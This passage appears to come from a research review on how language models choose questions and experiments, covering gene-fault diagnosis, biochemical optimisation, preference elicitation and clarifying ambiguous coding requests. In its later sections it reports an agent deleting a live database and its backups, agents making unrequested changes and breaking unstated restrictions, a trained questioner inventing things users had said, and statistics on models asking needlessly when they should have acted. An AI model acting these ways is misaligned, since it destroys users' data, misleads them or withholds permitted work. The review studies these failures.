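In 43 of the 60 organisms, at least one fault besides the true one could explain the initial symptoms, but an available experiment would rule it out. Of the experiments that agents ran on these organisms, 24.1% distinguished the true fault from such an alternative, compared with 19.2% expected from choosing at random.

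The remaining 76% of experiments could not help narrow down the candidates. If an experiment separates any two candidate faults, its result under the true fault must differ from its result under at least one of them, so it would be part of the 24.1%. But the agents could not have known in advance which experiments would fail to separate the candidates, because they still had to learn how the genes were connected. Those experiments may also have helped them learn the connections.

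In 91% of sessions, the agent ran at least one experiment that separated the true fault from an alternative. This takes little skill, since a dozen random experiments would include one about 92% of the time if each had a 19.2% chance of doing so in every organism. But agents identified the fault in only 30% of these sessions. One agent ran three experiments whose results all counted against a particular gene, ran 14 more, and then named that gene as the fault.

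Agents that had both raised and lowered the activity of the causal gene identified it 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had changed its activity in only one direction. Testing in both directions may make the evidence clearer, but agents that already suspect the right gene are also more likely to test it thoroughly.

Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same records of finished experiments, nearly all from Opus 4.6, and two possible faults, to find out where the reasoning fails. When the records included the result expected under each fault for every experiment, the models picked the right fault 88% to 100% of the time. When the models had to work out the expected results themselves, they picked the right fault 51% to 74% of the time.

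Calculating an EIG requires the same predictions, so this weakness probably also affects how models choose experiments. In Twenty Questions, a model can predict the answer for each hypothesis from general knowledge, although the 2024 models still proposed hypotheses that contradicted earlier answers. In these experiments, it has to work out how a change spreads through an unfamiliar network.

The models also read too much into weak evidence. When the predictions of two faults differed by less than the measurement noise, the correct answer was that the result did not distinguish them. The models gave that answer only 30% to 53% of the time. Otherwise, they usually chose the fault whose prediction was slightly closer to the result.

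### Choosing biochemical experiments

Many laboratory experiments aim to find the best option rather than explain how something works. The experimenter must balance testing options that look good against testing options whose results are uncertain. A standard method is Bayesian optimisation. A statistical model estimates the result of every possible experiment and how uncertain that estimate is, and a fixed rule uses both to pick the next experiments.

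*LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared such optimisers with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7. The comparison used seven sets of existing results, each with 301 to 159,129 options, covering proteins, chemical reactions, catalysts, peptides and solar-cell molecules. Each model had ten rounds and picked three to ten experiments per round.

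The models with reasoning averaged about 0.7 on a scale where random choice scores 0 and the best optimiser for each dataset scores 1. They beat the best optimiser on two datasets, but on average no version of the models beat the optimisers' mean score.

Chemical knowledge helped a little on average but sometimes misled the models. In one reaction, the best option included a little-known ligand, a molecule that binds to the metal catalyst. GPT-5.4 used this ligand in 5.6% of its experiments and more often chose one that appears far more frequently in the literature. When the researchers replaced the chemical names with unrelated words, such as types of car and tree, GPT-5.4 used the best ligand in 48.5% of its experiments.

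### Intending to explore

The models mentioned exploration in 92% of their written reasoning. To check whether they followed through, Akke and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate how strongly each passage expressed an intention to explore, and compared the ratings with three measures of the experiments chosen:

- **Novelty:** the share of components, such as the solvent or temperature, in which an experiment differs from the most similar one already tested.
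- **Rarity:** how seldom its components have appeared in earlier experiments.
- **Coverage:** how many components appear for the first time.

After adjusting for exploration becoming harder over a campaign, the models' intention to explore did not correlate with novelty or rarity and correlated only weakly with coverage. Akke and colleagues describe this as a lack of ability rather than intention, because the models usually included the options they had said they wanted to explore.

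These measures are called information gain, but none of them is an expected information gain (EIG). For example, if an experiment has five components, changing only the solvent scores 0.2 for novelty, even if the solvent's effect is the largest remaining uncertainty. A separate analysis, which uses a statistical model's uncertainty about each option, gives better evidence. By this measure, the models with reasoning avoided uncertain options more than any of the optimisers that use a statistical model did.

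Akke and colleagues attribute this to "context-stickiness", a tendency to choose options close to those already listed in the prompt. They also found that the models overreacted to new results. Rational questioners cannot predict which way the next result will shift their beliefs, because they would already have made any shift they could predict. The models' shifts were partly predictable and larger than the reduction in uncertainty justified, and the largest came after the first round.

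Telling the models to consider uncertainty across the whole range of options did not significantly change novelty, rarity or coverage. Giving them a tool with an optimiser's predictions and uncertainty estimates closed about half the gap in how often they chose uncertain options, and their stated intentions began to match their choices. Removing the list of past results from the prompt, so the model could learn from them only through the tool, brought its exploration close to that of an optimiser that explores by random sampling.

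However, neither change reliably improved the results. With only 30 to 100 experiments, staying close to a good option can work as well as learning about uncertain ones, and seven datasets were too few to show when exploring more helps.

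## Learning a person's preferences in a few questions

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions. It is less clear-cut than identifying a hidden animal or a faulty gene, which is fixed before the first question and does not change when asked about. Nobody can list every possible taste in films, and two different descriptions may amount to the same taste. Honest people give uncertain answers, such as "sometimes", and lose patience after a few questions. They may also have no settled preference until a question makes them think about it.

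### What five questions can separate

Suppose a person has one of 32 equally likely taste profiles, which is 5 bits of uncertainty. Five yes/no questions that provide 1 bit each identify the right profile, because 2⁵ = 32. Five questions that provide 0.4 bits each give only 2 bits in total, so the questioner still has to guess among about eight profiles.

This assumes that the person's profile is on the list and that the value of each question takes the earlier answers into account. Without the second assumption, the values can't be added, because two questions about the same thing may be worth 0.4 bits each on their own but barely more than 0.4 bits together.

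The four groups are also only an average, and the result depends on why the questions are weak. A question is worth 0.4 bits if only about 8% of the remaining profiles would lead to a "yes". After five such questions, the answers are all "no" about two times in three, which leaves 21 of the 32 profiles possible. A question that splits the profiles evenly is also worth 0.4 bits if people's answers contradict their profile about 15% of the time. With five such questions about five separate traits, taking every answer at face value gives the right profile about 45% of the time. Questions that split the profiles more evenly would solve the first problem, but the second calls for questions that people can answer more reliably.

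### Letting the model hold an interview

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes, an approach they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). The three topics were which online articles a person would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. Depending on the condition, GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes/no questions, or made up examples for the person to judge. Instead of being interviewed, other participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences or, for articles only, labelled existing examples. The experiment had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method.

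Each participant then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 predicted those judgements from the record of the session. The score was the probability GPT-4 gave to the participant's actual judgement, compared with the probability it gave before any interaction. This measures how useful the answers from the session were without requiring a list of possible preferences.

The interviews improved the predictions in all three subjects, though for email addresses the improvement was significant only with made-up examples. They led to better predictions than the participants' own paragraphs in six of ten comparisons, or seven of ten when the score also rewarded speed. Yes/no questions did better than the paragraphs in every subject, although the sample was too small to confirm this for the moral question. A bare "yes" or "no" provides at most one bit, but some participants also explained their answers.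 Participants rated the interviews as no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding.

People did not always describe their preferences correctly. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the participants' written paragraphs than with no information, though this could be chance.

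Li and colleagues also checked whether the interviews had changed what people wanted. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" answers from people GPT-4 had interviewed with the share from people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. This comparison would miss changes in opposite directions that cancelled out. Writing a paragraph may also shape a preference as much as answering questions does.

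GPT-4 chose all its questions guided only by prompting, so the experiment shows that an interview can help, but not how much better the questions could have been.

### From a product list to a list of features

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, used 150 simplified shopping tasks to test questions chosen by calculation. Each task had ten products of one type, such as phone cases, and GPT-4 played a customer who wanted one of them. Another copy of GPT-4 proposed eight yes/no questions and judged which answers would fit each product's description. A program then picked the question expected to leave the least uncertainty, measured as entropy, about which product the customer wanted.

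After three questions, this method found the right product more often than two prompted versions of GPT-4 did after four. They all used the same rule to choose a product from the answers, so the advantage came from the questions. Even the best possible strategy could find at most eight of the ten products after three yes/no answers.

This is close to Twenty Questions, because the customer's taste is just one item on a known list. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, replaced the products with features, so that the questioner could also predict choices between articles it had never asked about. Their method, OPEN, works as follows:

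1. GPT-4 lists ten features of news articles, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by importance.
2. A program describes a person's taste as ten weights, one for each feature. It starts with many random sets of weights, with more variation for the features that GPT-4 ranks highly.
3. The program considers comparisons between two options with two features each, and picks the one with the highest expected information gain (EIG).
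4. GPT-4 turns the comparison into a readable question, with an invented article to illustrate each option.
5. After the answer, the program favours the sets of weights that made that answer likely.

An option's score is the sum of the weights of its features. The probability that a person chooses option a over option b follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for comparisons:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of a − score of b))

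If the scores differ by 1, the person chooses the better option 73% of the time, and if they differ by 3, 95% of the time. The formula therefore allows for inconsistent choices when the scores are close. With a difference of 1, even someone who knew all the weights would have 0.84 bits of uncertainty about the answer, which the EIG subtracts.

About 40 people per condition answered questions for five minutes and then picked one New York Times article from each of 15 pairs. The score was how much predictions of these choices improved during the session. When the Bayesian model made the predictions, OPEN's comparisons improved them more than comparisons GPT-4 chose by itself. This is direct evidence from real people that calculating the EIG helps, although it covers only one topic and one model from 2023.

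OPEN also beat GPT-4 when GPT-4 both asked open questions and made the predictions, but this result is harder to interpret. OPEN starts with very little information about which article a person will prefer, while GPT-4's initial predictions may already reflect what most readers like, so a score based on improvement could favour OPEN. When GPT-4 made the predictions, its open questions did far better than comparisons of either kind, so the form of a question can matter more than choosing the best question of that form.

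In another condition, people saw the features of each option in a bare list and had to work out the question themselves. The predictions became much worse, and one participant reported being "thoroughly confused". The program still chose the comparisons by their EIG, but that calculation assumes that people understand the questions.

Handa and colleagues also had participants rank the ten features by importance. These rankings predicted the participants' choices poorly, so asking people what matters to them would not have replaced the comparisons.

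### Five questions about films

In BED-LLM's film experiment, a hypothesis is a paragraph about a person's taste. Choudhury and colleagues took the ratings of 200 real users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site. OpenAI's o3 model turned each user's ratings into a paragraph of five to seven sentences about what the user likes and dislikes. A language model given this paragraph then played the user and answered five multiple-choice questions. Each question had five options, the last always "none of the above".

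An answer chosen from five options can provide up to 2.32 bits, so five questions could provide up to 11.6 bits. The program compared eight candidate questions at each turn but aimed for only five or more hypothetical profiles. With exactly five equally weighted profiles, no question could have an estimated EIG above 2.32 bits, however many different tastes people could have. As in Twenty Questions, the short list of profiles only needs to be good enough to rank the questions.

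The program again estimated uncertainty about the answers rather than about the hypotheses, since many differently worded paragraphs can describe the same taste.

After each answer, the questioner recommended ten films, and the model playing the user rated each from 1 to 5. Prompting alone was more competitive here than in Twenty Questions, but calculating the EIG still led to higher ratings. The advantage was clearest when the questioner and the answerer came from different model families. Choosing questions by the entropy of the answer was no better than prompting alone, because many answers about taste are unpredictable even when the profile is known.

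Prompting may have done well partly because a recommendation can succeed without identifying the profile. Which genres someone likes is an obvious first thing to ask, and a popular film may suit many profiles. In Twenty Questions, by contrast, a close but wrong guess counts as a failure.

The same model answered the questions and rated the films, and it based its ratings on a paragraph rather than a person's experience. Comparing the recommendations with the original MovieLens ratings would be a useful test, at least for films the real user had seen.

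### Learning from other people's preferences

Preferences tend to be correlated, so one answer can provide information about several of them. Suppose half of all users want detailed explanations. Of these, 80% also want worked examples, compared with 20% of the other users. Asking whether a user wants detailed explanations then provides 1 bit of information about that preference and 0.28 bits about whether they want worked examples.

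*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses such patterns to personalise answers to maths, medical and everyday questions. Its method, CAPE, considers 15 things users might care about in each task, such as the level of detail. Each simulated user cares about only two to four of them. If a user cares about three, five questions chosen at random would miss all three about a quarter of the time.

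CAPE learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences go together. It then asks a new user five questions, updates its belief after each answer and predicts the user's whole profile, including preferences it never asked about. GPT-4.1 uses the predicted profile to write the final response.

These responses scored 80.8% for agreement with the users' preferences. Responses based on questions from an 8-billion-parameter language model trained with reinforcement learning to ask questions scored 68.5%. When two users gave different answers to the same question, CAPE changed its next question 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the trained model.

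Most of CAPE's advantage came from knowing which preferences go together. Adapting the questions to the user's answers saved only about one question per conversation. The method also needs complete profiles from other people, which are much easier to get from simulated users than from real ones.

Asking without this knowledge can make responses worse. Bose and colleagues cite results from PrefDisco, the 2026 benchmark that supplied their tasks and users. When leading models tried to elicit preferences, 29% of attempts led to responses that suited the user less well than a generic one.

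### Models disagree about what is worth asking

The value of a question also depends on what the questioner is trying to achieve. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, give the example of a recruiter who could ask a candidate either whether they would relocate or whether they prefer coffee to tea. Each answer can provide one bit, but the first is far more useful. In a journalistic interview or an oral history, there may be no fixed decision to make or list of facts to collect. If a candidate mentions having worked at NASA, for example, the interviewer can ask questions nobody had planned.

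De Lima and Yang asked 11 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters whether pieces of information were worth pursuing for various purposes, and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Agreement between models was limited, with most pairwise correlations ranging from 0.20 to 0.60.

The researchers then simulated interviews about controversial topics. At each of 100 steps, a model scored seven views that the participant might hold, and a program picked the highest-scoring one. A simulated coin toss decided whether the participant held that view. Phi-4-mini covered 23 topics on average, Qwen2.5-14B covered 45, and random choice covered 33. The instructions did not mention breadth or depth, so these differences came from the models' own preferences. The differences do not show which model interviews best, because the researchers did not measure the value of what each one learned.

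Qwen2.5-14B discounted repeated information only when the prompt said it was less valuable. With that instruction, showing the model the earlier answers lowered its average score for views similar to ones already confirmed from 0.82 to 0.26. Without it, the score barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.89. Qwen2.5-7B did not discount such views under either prompt. Some of the people GPT-4 interviewed in the OPEN study also complained about repetition, and one said the chatbot kept asking "the same exact question in the same way".

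### Do simulated users exaggerate the gains?

| Experiment | Source of the answers | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| GATE, Li and colleagues | 388 people | The same people's judgements of new cases |
| Shopping, Piriyakulkij and colleagues | GPT-4 | Match with the hidden product |
| OPEN, Handa and colleagues | About 40 people per condition | The same people's choices of articles |
| Films, Choudhury and colleagues | A language model | The same model |
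| CAPE, Bose and colleagues | A language model | A language model |

Simulated users can make questions look more informative than they would be with people. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) found that simulated participants exaggerated their preferences, which made them easier to infer. With real participants, the algorithms for inferring preferences provided no benefit. Simulated users who always answer in line with their profile also make questions look more informative, because real people answer less consistently.

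Cooperative users can also reward bad questioning. When Bose and colleagues tried simulated users who elaborated on their answers, the model trained by reinforcement learning began making up things the user had said earlier, and the simulated user accepted them. Their main tests used simulated users who answered briefly and volunteered nothing.

Other differences between simulated users and people may hide the benefit of good questions. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users were more alike and gave more information at the start. A good question has less uncertainty to remove if users are alike or have already volunteered the important facts. *Distorted Perspectives of LLM-Simulated Preferences* (2026) lists low variability and a tendency to agree among the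 known distortions of simulated preferences.

*Lost in Simulation* (2026) measured how often AI agents completed tasks for users, and found that tests with simulated users can both underestimate and overestimate success with people. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated users, they succeeded 31% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where they succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, they succeeded 39% of the time with people. Part of the first gap may be chance, because agents had only a few simulated attempts at each task and will have failed them all on some tasks through bad luck. These tasks test more than questioning, but the results show that no fixed correction can turn simulated results into human ones.

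GATE also tried replacing people with GPT-4, which imitated them well for articles and email addresses but not for moral judgements. Simulated users therefore need checking in each subject, ideally by running the same comparison with real users. *PRISM-X* (2026) does this for personalised models. It brought back 530 people from an earlier study and had them rank four models, including one trained on their own past ratings.

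### When the most informative question is the wrong one

People may not answer a question that takes too much effort. Fukuda and Inoue (2026), in *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, consider a survey that estimates how popular each of several products is. Asking people to choose among all the products may reveal more than asking about three, but fewer may reply. They therefore multiply the EIG by the probability of getting a reply:

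effective EIG = P(reply) × EIG

For example, a question with an EIG of 1.5 bits that 40% of people answer has an effective EIG of 0.6 bits. A shorter question with an EIG of 0.9 bits that 80% answer is the better choice, because its effective EIG is 0.72 bits. The program estimates the reply rate for each number of options as the survey goes on.

In a simulation with simulated respondents, seven products and 100 questions, choosing questions by ordinary EIG gave a final squared error of 0.0152, compared with 0.0130 for random questions and 0.0119 for effective EIG. This shows that ignoring refusals can increase error, but not how often it does in real surveys.

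The formula also treats a refusal as the loss of one question. That makes sense in a survey of many people, where the next person may still reply. In a conversation with one person, though, an annoying question may end the exchange and lose every later answer too. The method by Dong and colleagues fits this situation better because it weighs the value of an answer against the burden on the user.

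Recent studies suggest that the burden of a question depends on when it is asked and who is asked. In *When and How to Ask* (2026), people chose between possible replies in conversations with a recommendation system. Early on, they mostly preferred questions about attributes to questions about particular items, but neither type was best at every stage. This is consistent with guessing games, where broad questions are most useful while many candidates remain.

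In *What Makes a Question Curious?* (2026), participants in the United States most often preferred a direct answer over a question that GPT-5.5 had written to arouse their curiosity. They were most open to such questions when the user had asked for advice or for help with creative work or research. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) found that reactions to being questioned varied more between users than between tasks. Participants also began to form preferences about how the system should ask questions, so a model may have to learn these preferences too.

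A question can also be intrusive. Asking about someone's religion or income might have a high EIG because the answer predicts many other preferences, but the formula doesn't account for the person's wish to keep it private. Li and colleagues warn that a small amount of information about a user can sometimes predict a broader range of personal characteristics. CAPE saves users effort by predicting preferences it never asked about, but those predictions could also reveal things they chose not to mention.

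Finally, an informative answer may be irrelevant to the decision, like the answer to the mammal question when the decision was whether to wear gloves. If a service has to recommend one of two comedies, the answer to "Do you like horror films?" might provide a full bit of information about the user's general taste without affecting which comedy it should recommend.

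## Asking a user to clarify a request

In most of the experiments described so far, the questioner's task was to find something out. But a user who requests software or a database report wants the work done, and the model can always start without asking. To clarify a request well, the model has to notice that it leaves something unspecified, decide whether the missing detail is worth interrupting the user for, and choose the question that best distinguishes the plausible interpretations. Unlike a logic puzzle, a real request rarely comes with an exact list of the facts that would settle it, so experimenters usually remove details from a complete request and observe what the model does.

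### Comparing possible solutions

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, concentrate on the choice of question. They suspect that models are better at solving problems than at asking about them, so their method finds questions by comparing solutions:

1. The model writes several different solutions that fit the request so far.
2. It proposes several questions.
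3. For each question, the method works out what the answer would be if each solution were the right one.
4. It asks the question with the highest expected information gain (EIG), treating the solutions as equally likely, which favours even splits.
5. It adds the user's answer to the request and starts again with solutions that fit the longer version.

BED-LLM follows much the same plan in Twenty Questions. With code, the question is a test input, such as a short list of numbers. Step 3 then doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because running each candidate program on the input shows what that program would return.

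One of the researchers' examples asks for a function that will "remove all elements that occur more than once" from a list of integers. They point out that it could keep one copy of a repeated number or none. Suppose it is also unclear whether copies count as repeats only when they are next to each other. That makes four readings:

| Reading | Result for 1, 2, 3 | Result for 4, 4, 3 | Result for 4, 4, 3, 4 |
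|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one copy, repeats anywhere | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3 |
| Keep one copy, neighbours only | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3 | 4, 3, 4 |
| Keep no copy, repeats anywhere | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Keep no copy, neighbours only | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3, 4 |
| EIG of asking for the result | 0 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |

*An invented extension of the researchers' example, with four equally likely readings.*

Asking what the function should return for 1, 2, 3 is useless, because all four programs return the same list. Asking about 4, 4, 3 splits the readings evenly, and asking about 4, 4, 3, 4 identifies the right one. If the user can only confirm or reject a proposed result, "Should 4, 4, 3, 4 become 4, 3?" gives only 0.81 bits, and the question about 4, 4, 3 is better. The answer to a careful-sounding question such as "Can the list contain negative numbers?" would not favour any reading, because all four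 programs treat negative numbers like any others.

Kobalczyk and colleagues tested the method on two sets of programming problems, the simple HumanEval and the harder APPS. They left out problems that the models already solved almost every time.

| Questions | HumanEval, GPT-3.5-turbo | HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | APPS, GPT-3.5-turbo | APPS, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm or reject, model's own | 71% | 80% | 62% | 63% |
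| Confirm or reject, highest EIG | 86% | 82% | 71% | 75% |
| Give the result, model's own | 76% | 84% | 70% | 75% |
| Give the result, highest EIG | 85% | 84% | 77% | 87% |

*Share of generated programs that pass the hidden tests after four questions, from Kobalczyk and colleagues.*

Choosing questions by EIG helped GPT-4o-mini by about 12 percentage points on APPS but hardly at all on HumanEval, where it already got about 70% right without asking anything. Some of the improvement has nothing to do with ambiguity. As the researchers acknowledge, a program can also fail because the task is too hard for the model, and examples of correct results help with that too. The answers came from running the correct program, so the simulated user never made a mistake or had to think. The method also assumes that someone has already decided to ask. The researchers leave open how to recognise that a request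 is ambiguous and how to know when to stop asking.

### When a gap is worth a question

One simple rule is to ask whenever the sampled programs disagree. *CONTRA* (2026) finds that an earlier method of this kind, ClarifyGPT, asks many unnecessary questions, while methods that leave the decision to the model often miss necessary ones. Sampled programs can disagree because one has a bug, for example, and clarifying the request would not resolve that disagreement.

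*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact rule for when to ask. Suppose a group wants help choosing a flat but has not said whether rent or commuting time matters more. If the same flat is best either way, the model should act. If the best flat depends on the priority, it should ask. If no flat meets the group's limits on rent and commuting, knowing the priority won't help, so the model should propose the smallest permitted change to the limits.

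Their test has 4,320 problems about choosing flats, scheduling meetings, allocating objects and matching partners. The problems come in pairs, with one where the model should act and one where it should ask or relax a limit. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of the problems and got both halves right in 85.6% of the pairs. Of its 321 errors, 303 were in problems where it should have acted, an error rate of 14%, compared with less than 1% where it should have asked or relaxed a limit. Claude-5-Sonnet showed the same pattern, with 468 of its 551 errors in problems where it should have acted.

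Much of this over-caution depends on the instructions. In a separate set of 540 pairs, GPT-6 Astra got both halves of a pair right 76.7% of the time with the original wording and 98.3% when the prompt specified what each kind of response had to contain. The prompts also listed asking and relaxing among the possible decisions, so these results are little evidence of whether a model would notice a gap by itself.

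### Noticing the gap

*ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with images. In one of seven scenarios, coloured blocks cover an object the model has to name. The model can choose one of four names, say it does not know, or ask the user to move the blocks. In other scenarios, it can ask for a sharper picture, another camera angle or more strokes in a sketch. The researchers removed images that the models could often identify without help.

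The 22 models averaged 79.8% accuracy when they saw a clear image from the start, but only about 17% when they had to ask for one. For the objects behind blocks, the average fell from 98.3% to 8.2%. The three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and GPT-5.2, identified none of these objects and almost never asked the user to move the blocks. Most of the other models were open models from 2023 to 2025, some very small, so the averages are weak evidence about the best current systems. The scoring also counts "I do not know" as a failure, although a user would usually prefer it to a wrong name.

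Some models asked more often than others, but not always because they could identify useful requests. When the useful requests were replaced with irrelevant ones, such as asking to rewind the video when the image was a sketch, one version of LLaVA-NeXT chose the irrelevant requests 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the useful ones. It was apparently avoiding the answer "I do not know". A hint that help was available made the models ask more, but average accuracy rose only to 25.8%. In 16% of cases they kept asking until they ran out of turns.

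A language model can be unsure about the request or about what to do next. A shopping agent, for example, may be unsure which product to choose because the user never mentioned a colour or because many products look alike, and it should ask a question only in the first case. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore had agents rate their doubt about the request separately from their confidence in the next action, and ask for clarification if that doubt reached 0.5. Matsnev tested five models, including GPT-5.1, on shopping and household tasks, half of which lacked an important detail.

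The score, F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's clarification requests that came in incomplete tasks) with recall (the share of incomplete tasks in which it asked). The separate ratings raised average F1 to 0.46 for shopping tasks and 0.68 for household tasks, well above the scores with earlier prompts. But when half the tasks are incomplete, an agent that asks in every task scores 0.67, which is higher than the shopping average and about the same as the household average.

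The models also failed in different ways. In the household tasks, 94% of the tasks GPT-5.1 asked about were incomplete (its precision), but it didn't ask about half of the incomplete tasks. In the shopping tasks, GPT-OSS-120B's scores imply that it asked about 84% of the complete requests and only 26% of the incomplete ones. One possible reason is that a long, detailed request may match no product exactly, which could prompt the model to ask a question even when the user has left nothing out.

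### Agents at work

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred parts of 48 computer tasks. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its work). The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, 12.5% when the goal was missing, and 19.4% when necessary context was missing.

The agents asked for clarification in only 8.5% to 10.7% of incomplete tasks with three of the harnesses and in 26.6% with the fourth. Asking rates varied more between harnesses than between models, so a low rate doesn't depend only on the model. Nobody answered the agents' questions, so the researchers estimated the benefit of answers by replacing each run in which the agent asked with the same system's results on the complete task. By this estimate, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to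 36.6% when the goal was missing.

When the user left out a restriction, the agents finished the job as often as before, but they broke that restriction in every finished run. They rarely asked questions in these tasks, and the estimated benefit of answers was only about three percentage points. This part of the test is harsh because a request can look complete when a restriction is missing.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) put three to five gaps into each of 300 database and software tasks. An agent could ask questions at any time. A language model supplied the missing detail if the question targeted a gap, and otherwise replied only that the question was irrelevant.

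| Questioner | Tasks | Success, all details given | Success, has to ask | Gaps asked about | Questions on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | software | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |
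| Gemini 3.1 Pro | software | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | software | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | software | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |

*Results from Trinh and colleagues. Success means that at least one of three attempts passed.*

The drop in success makes the agents look worse at asking than they are, because one unresolved gap is enough to fail a task. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, independently, it resolves all four in only 14% of attempts. Given three attempts, it has a 36% chance of doing so at least once. Claude Opus 4.6's 39% in the database tasks is close to that 36%. The GPT models mostly failed by not asking, although about half of the questions they did ask were on target.

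Agents could discover many of the gaps only while working on the task. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the database tasks but not inspect the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could inspect the database. An agent required to ask all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of the gaps.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, had agents ask all their questions before starting work, because clients may not be available throughout a long project. They told the agents to clarify important details with a simulated client and set no fixed limit on questions. The 100 tasks come from freelance software jobs that paid at least $4,000 each.

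| Questioner | No questions | After asking | All requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

*Share of projects that passed every test.*

In SWE-Clar, asking closed 62% of the gap for GPT-5.6 Luna and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, with 67% after asking. This is the strongest evidence here that recent agents can get much of what they need when told to ask. It doesn't show that they would choose to ask. The scores are higher than in HiL-Bench, but that doesn't prove newer models ask better questions, because SWE-Clar's client also answered broad questions that HiL-Bench would have rejected as irrelevant.

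The agents sometimes got an initially hidden requirement wrong even after the client had fully explained it. In a separate test after the conversation, they gave wrong answers on 3% to 6% of these requirements, depending on the model.

### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose a request has four equally likely readings, and the user has to spend ten minutes correcting a program based on the wrong one. A guess is wrong three times in four, so guessing takes 7.5 minutes of the user's time on average. If each yes/no question takes three minutes to answer, asking one that splits the readings evenly and then guessing takes 8 minutes on average, 3 for the question and 5 for corrections. Asking a second question to identify the right reading brings the total down to 6 minutes. An agent that considers only one question at a time would guess immediately, because it would compare 7.5 minutes with 8 and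 miss the option of asking twice.

Some mistakes can't be corrected quickly. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident at a company called PocketOS, where an agent was reportedly working on a test system. It deleted the company's live database and backups, disrupting the car-rental businesses that relied on them.

The researchers built 69 maintenance tasks around documented incidents, software flaws and tool behaviour. They wrote 32 versions of each request, varying how clearly it stated the action and its target, and how much damage a mistake could do. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary 56% to 68% of the time, depending on the agent and model. Unclear targets led to many of these errors. The agents were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system,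 although higher stakes should make asking a question more worthwhile.

### What a needless question costs

Asking for permission before every action is not a good remedy either. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of permission requests. An answer that is "yes" 93% of the time provides at most 0.37 bits of information, and less if users have stopped reading the requests. Anthropic gives fatigue from repeated requests as a reason to let the agent act with fewer interruptions.

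Models can also mistake a different problem for an ambiguous request and ask a needless question. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested older models, including GPT-4o, on questions they could not answer immediately. Depending on the case, the right response was to search for documents, reason further or ask the user. The four models analysed recognised 76% to 97% of the ambiguous requests, but only about 40% of the requests they called ambiguous actually were, which is close to the share of ambiguous requests in the test. In one example, the user wanted a yoga class in New York and the model had documents about classes in London. The model asked whether the user meant London, when it should have searched again.

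In software tasks with a simulated user, *Asking What Matters* (2026) finds that performance often levels off or declines as the agent asks more questions, while the burden on the user keeps rising. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of its judgement. *CLEAT* (2026) compares agents on a mix of vague and complete instructions, and finds that some agents that ask at similar rates differ substantially in how often they correctly decide whether to ask. The agent trained in that paper asked for clarification on 86% of the vague instructions and made the right decision in 84% of all cases.

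Training can teach a model to ask, but the result depends on how the training rewards questions. De Min and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model, with a reward of 1 for naming the object correctly. When the reward for a useful request for help was 0.75, the model's accuracy across the seven scenarios rose from 11.0% to 38.6%, and it made about one request per image. When the reward for a request was also 1, the model made about 15 requests per image and rarely named the object.

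## Where the questioning fails, and why

To get the information it needs by asking questions, a model has to detect that something is missing, consider the right hypotheses, generate possible questions, choose a good one, use the answer and stop asking at the right time. Most experiments measure only the combined result, but a few changed one step and kept the others mostly the same. Together, they found failures at all six steps.

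| Step | Case that isolates it | Finding | Remedy tested |
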